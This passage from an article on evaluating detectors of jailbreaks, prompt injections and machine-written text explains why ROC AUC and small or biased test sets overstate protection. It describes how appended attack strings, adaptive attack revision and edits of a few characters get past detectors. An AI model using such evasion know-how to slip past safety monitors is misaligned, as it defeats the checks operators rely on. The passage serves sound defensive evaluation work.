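Only the detector's threshold changes between the rows. An evaluation that used only Dolly would have reported 96.5% detection at about 5% false alarms, but an operator with real users would have got nearly five times as many false alarms. The problem also affected detectors other than MTK. Thresholds set on Dolly produced more false alarms than intended on WildChat in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chatbot, including some with a simple baseline that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

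ROC AUC, or AUROC, hides the difference because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that nobody would use. These are the results for Llama-3:

| Detector | ROC AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Improbable-text baseline | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
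| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

MTK has the highest ROC AUC, but at a 1% false alarm rate it catches less than half as many attacks as the probe and barely more than the baseline. The baseline catches 16% of attacks at that rate, and about half of those come from a single attack family, which it catches every time. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect for this chatbot, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking.

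That single family, SAA, attaches a long string to a harmful request. MTK's ROC AUC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.918, but it caught only one of the 500 samples at the 5% false positive threshold. Both results are possible because if every attack scores higher than 92% of benign prompts but lower than the top 5%, the ROC AUC is at least 0.92 and the detector catches none of the attacks. On Llama-2, SAA detection rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false positive rate was allowed to rise from 5.4% to 7.6%.

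Tehabsim and colleagues then noticed that the 500 released SAA samples all repeated the same underlying request and differed mainly in the added string. The set was therefore closer to one example than to 500, and MTK might have been missing that request rather than the attack family. They built SAA-850 to check this by applying the same kind of attack to 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, so the repeated request wasn't the cause of the misses. On Mistral it caught 99.9%. Without the added strings, it caught more than 93% on both Llama models.

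The strings were not adjusted to the new requests, so some of the 850 may no longer work as attacks. The rates measure how many attack prompts MTK detects, which may differ from how much harm it prevents. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of usable harm.

They also replaced 200 of MTK's reference prompts with SAA-like ones, which is similar to adding attack samples to training data. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, that average fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and SAA detection also fell. Developers who tested only SAA on Llama-3 would have seen perfect detection and missed the decline on other attacks.

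### Attacked test sets for machine-written text

*Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an early broad stress test of detectors for machine-written text, tested 8 detectors against 12 attacks by attackers who knew nothing about the detectors. Performance fell by 35% on average, and almost no detector withstood every attack. The drop is measured relative to each detector's original ROC AUC, which understates the damage because guessing already scores 0.5. GLTR, for example, kept 48% of its original 0.84, which leaves about 0.41, worse than guessing.

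Their results on unaltered text also show that ROC AUC is a poor guide to performance at a particular threshold. One detector had a ROC AUC of 0.92 but caught 5.4% of machine-written texts at a 5% false positive rate, while another had a ROC AUC of 0.88 and caught 81.2%.

*MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of test into a standard procedure with 26 detectors and 12 attacks. The software alters only the machine-written texts. It sets each detector's threshold during training and uses it on both the original and the attacked test set. The false positive rate is therefore the same on both, and any drop in detection must come from the attack. The attack success rate counts only texts that the detector classified correctly before the alteration.

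This design can't show whether a detector has learned to treat signs of editing as evidence that a machine wrote the text. Developers can check this by applying the same alterations to human texts, as Zhu and colleagues did with benign comments. Developers also need to reset the threshold after retraining.

### Rebuilding the attack

Samples that evaded the old detector are a biased test of the new one. Suppose a detector misses 200 of 1,000 attacks. Its developers retrain it on the same data, and because training is partly random, the new version also misses 200, including 150 of the same ones. If they test the new version only on the 200 samples that evaded the old one, attack success seems to fall from 100% to 75%, though the detector is no better. To compare the versions fairly, developers should run the attack again from the same seeds against each one, with the same limits on time and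 queries.

Evaluations often don't test detectors against attacks revised to defeat them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that researchers measured resistance to a known set of attacks and readers mistook it for resistance to attackers. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, let through up to 50% of attacks that had been revised against them. The revised attacks covered only 40 cases per model, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate across all cases could well be lower. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found more generally that adaptive attackers can defeat defences trained on fixed sets of attacks.

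The usual reply is that training can still make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, but they test whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. To measure that difficulty, researchers have used the time human attackers need, the number of queries to the detector, and how much an attacker has to change the text. Wang and colleagues call this last measure the attack's budget. They count changed characters for typing errors and measure the change in meaning for paraphrases. Changing two to six characters in a text of about 120 tokens made most of the detectors they tested perform worse than guessing. If adversarial training raised that number to 40, the attack might still work, but the text would be visibly damaged.

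Whether needing more attempts matters depends on the attacker. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, an attacker needs two attempts on average. If training lowers that chance to 5%, the attacker needs 20. Someone who spends ten minutes writing each attempt would then need more than three hours instead of 20 minutes, but a program may make 20 attempts in seconds, and one success may be reusable many times. The operator can get more protection from the same training by limiting attempts. If an account is closed after three failures, the training reduces the attacker's chance of getting through from 87.5% to about 14%.

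### Traffic collected later

To test on later traffic, developers freeze the detector and its threshold on one date and then collect inputs from the following weeks or months. Every training sample, including the hard negatives, has to come from before that date. After that date, attackers may find new methods and users may start sending new kinds of benign input.

Developers rarely know how many attacks the later traffic contains, so they must estimate misses by reviewing unflagged inputs, which has the difficulties described earlier. A low count of misses may also mean only that nobody tried hard to evade the detector during those weeks. Published evidence of this kind is scarce. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false alarms on ToxicChat and WildChat, which come from real users, but took all their attacks from published collections. Google's live test of its ad detector comes closer to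 this kind of evidence.

### What a small test can show

A detector that misses nothing in a test may still miss attacks in use. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A detector that misses 1% of adversarial samples still has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300 in a test, so a perfect result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 10,000 such samples could get about 100 through. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the developers would need to test about 3,000 samples without a miss.

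The same limit applies to false alarms. MGTEVAL's published comparison of detectors on unaltered text uses a test set of about 100 human and 100 machine-written texts. It reports detection at a 0.1% false positive rate, but a single false alarm among 100 human texts is already 1%. The reported figure is therefore the detection rate with no false alarms in the sample, and the true false positive rate could still be up to about 3%.

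The samples also have to be independent. If 300 attack samples are 30 versions each of 10 seeds, and the detector either catches or misses all versions of a seed, the test has only 10 independent results. The upper limit is then about 26%.

Small improvements need the same caution. Suppose the old detector misses 12 of 300 samples and the new one misses 6. Only the samples on which the two detectors disagree help show which is better. If the new detector catches 8 that the old one missed and misses 2 that the old one caught, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time between equally good detectors. Random choices inside the detector also cause results to vary. MTK's released configuration ranked first among 50 random runs on three chatbots and second on the fourth, by average ROC AUC, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

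These limits apply only to the kind of attack in the sample. A detector that catches 300 independent misspelled insults could still miss every sarcastic insult.
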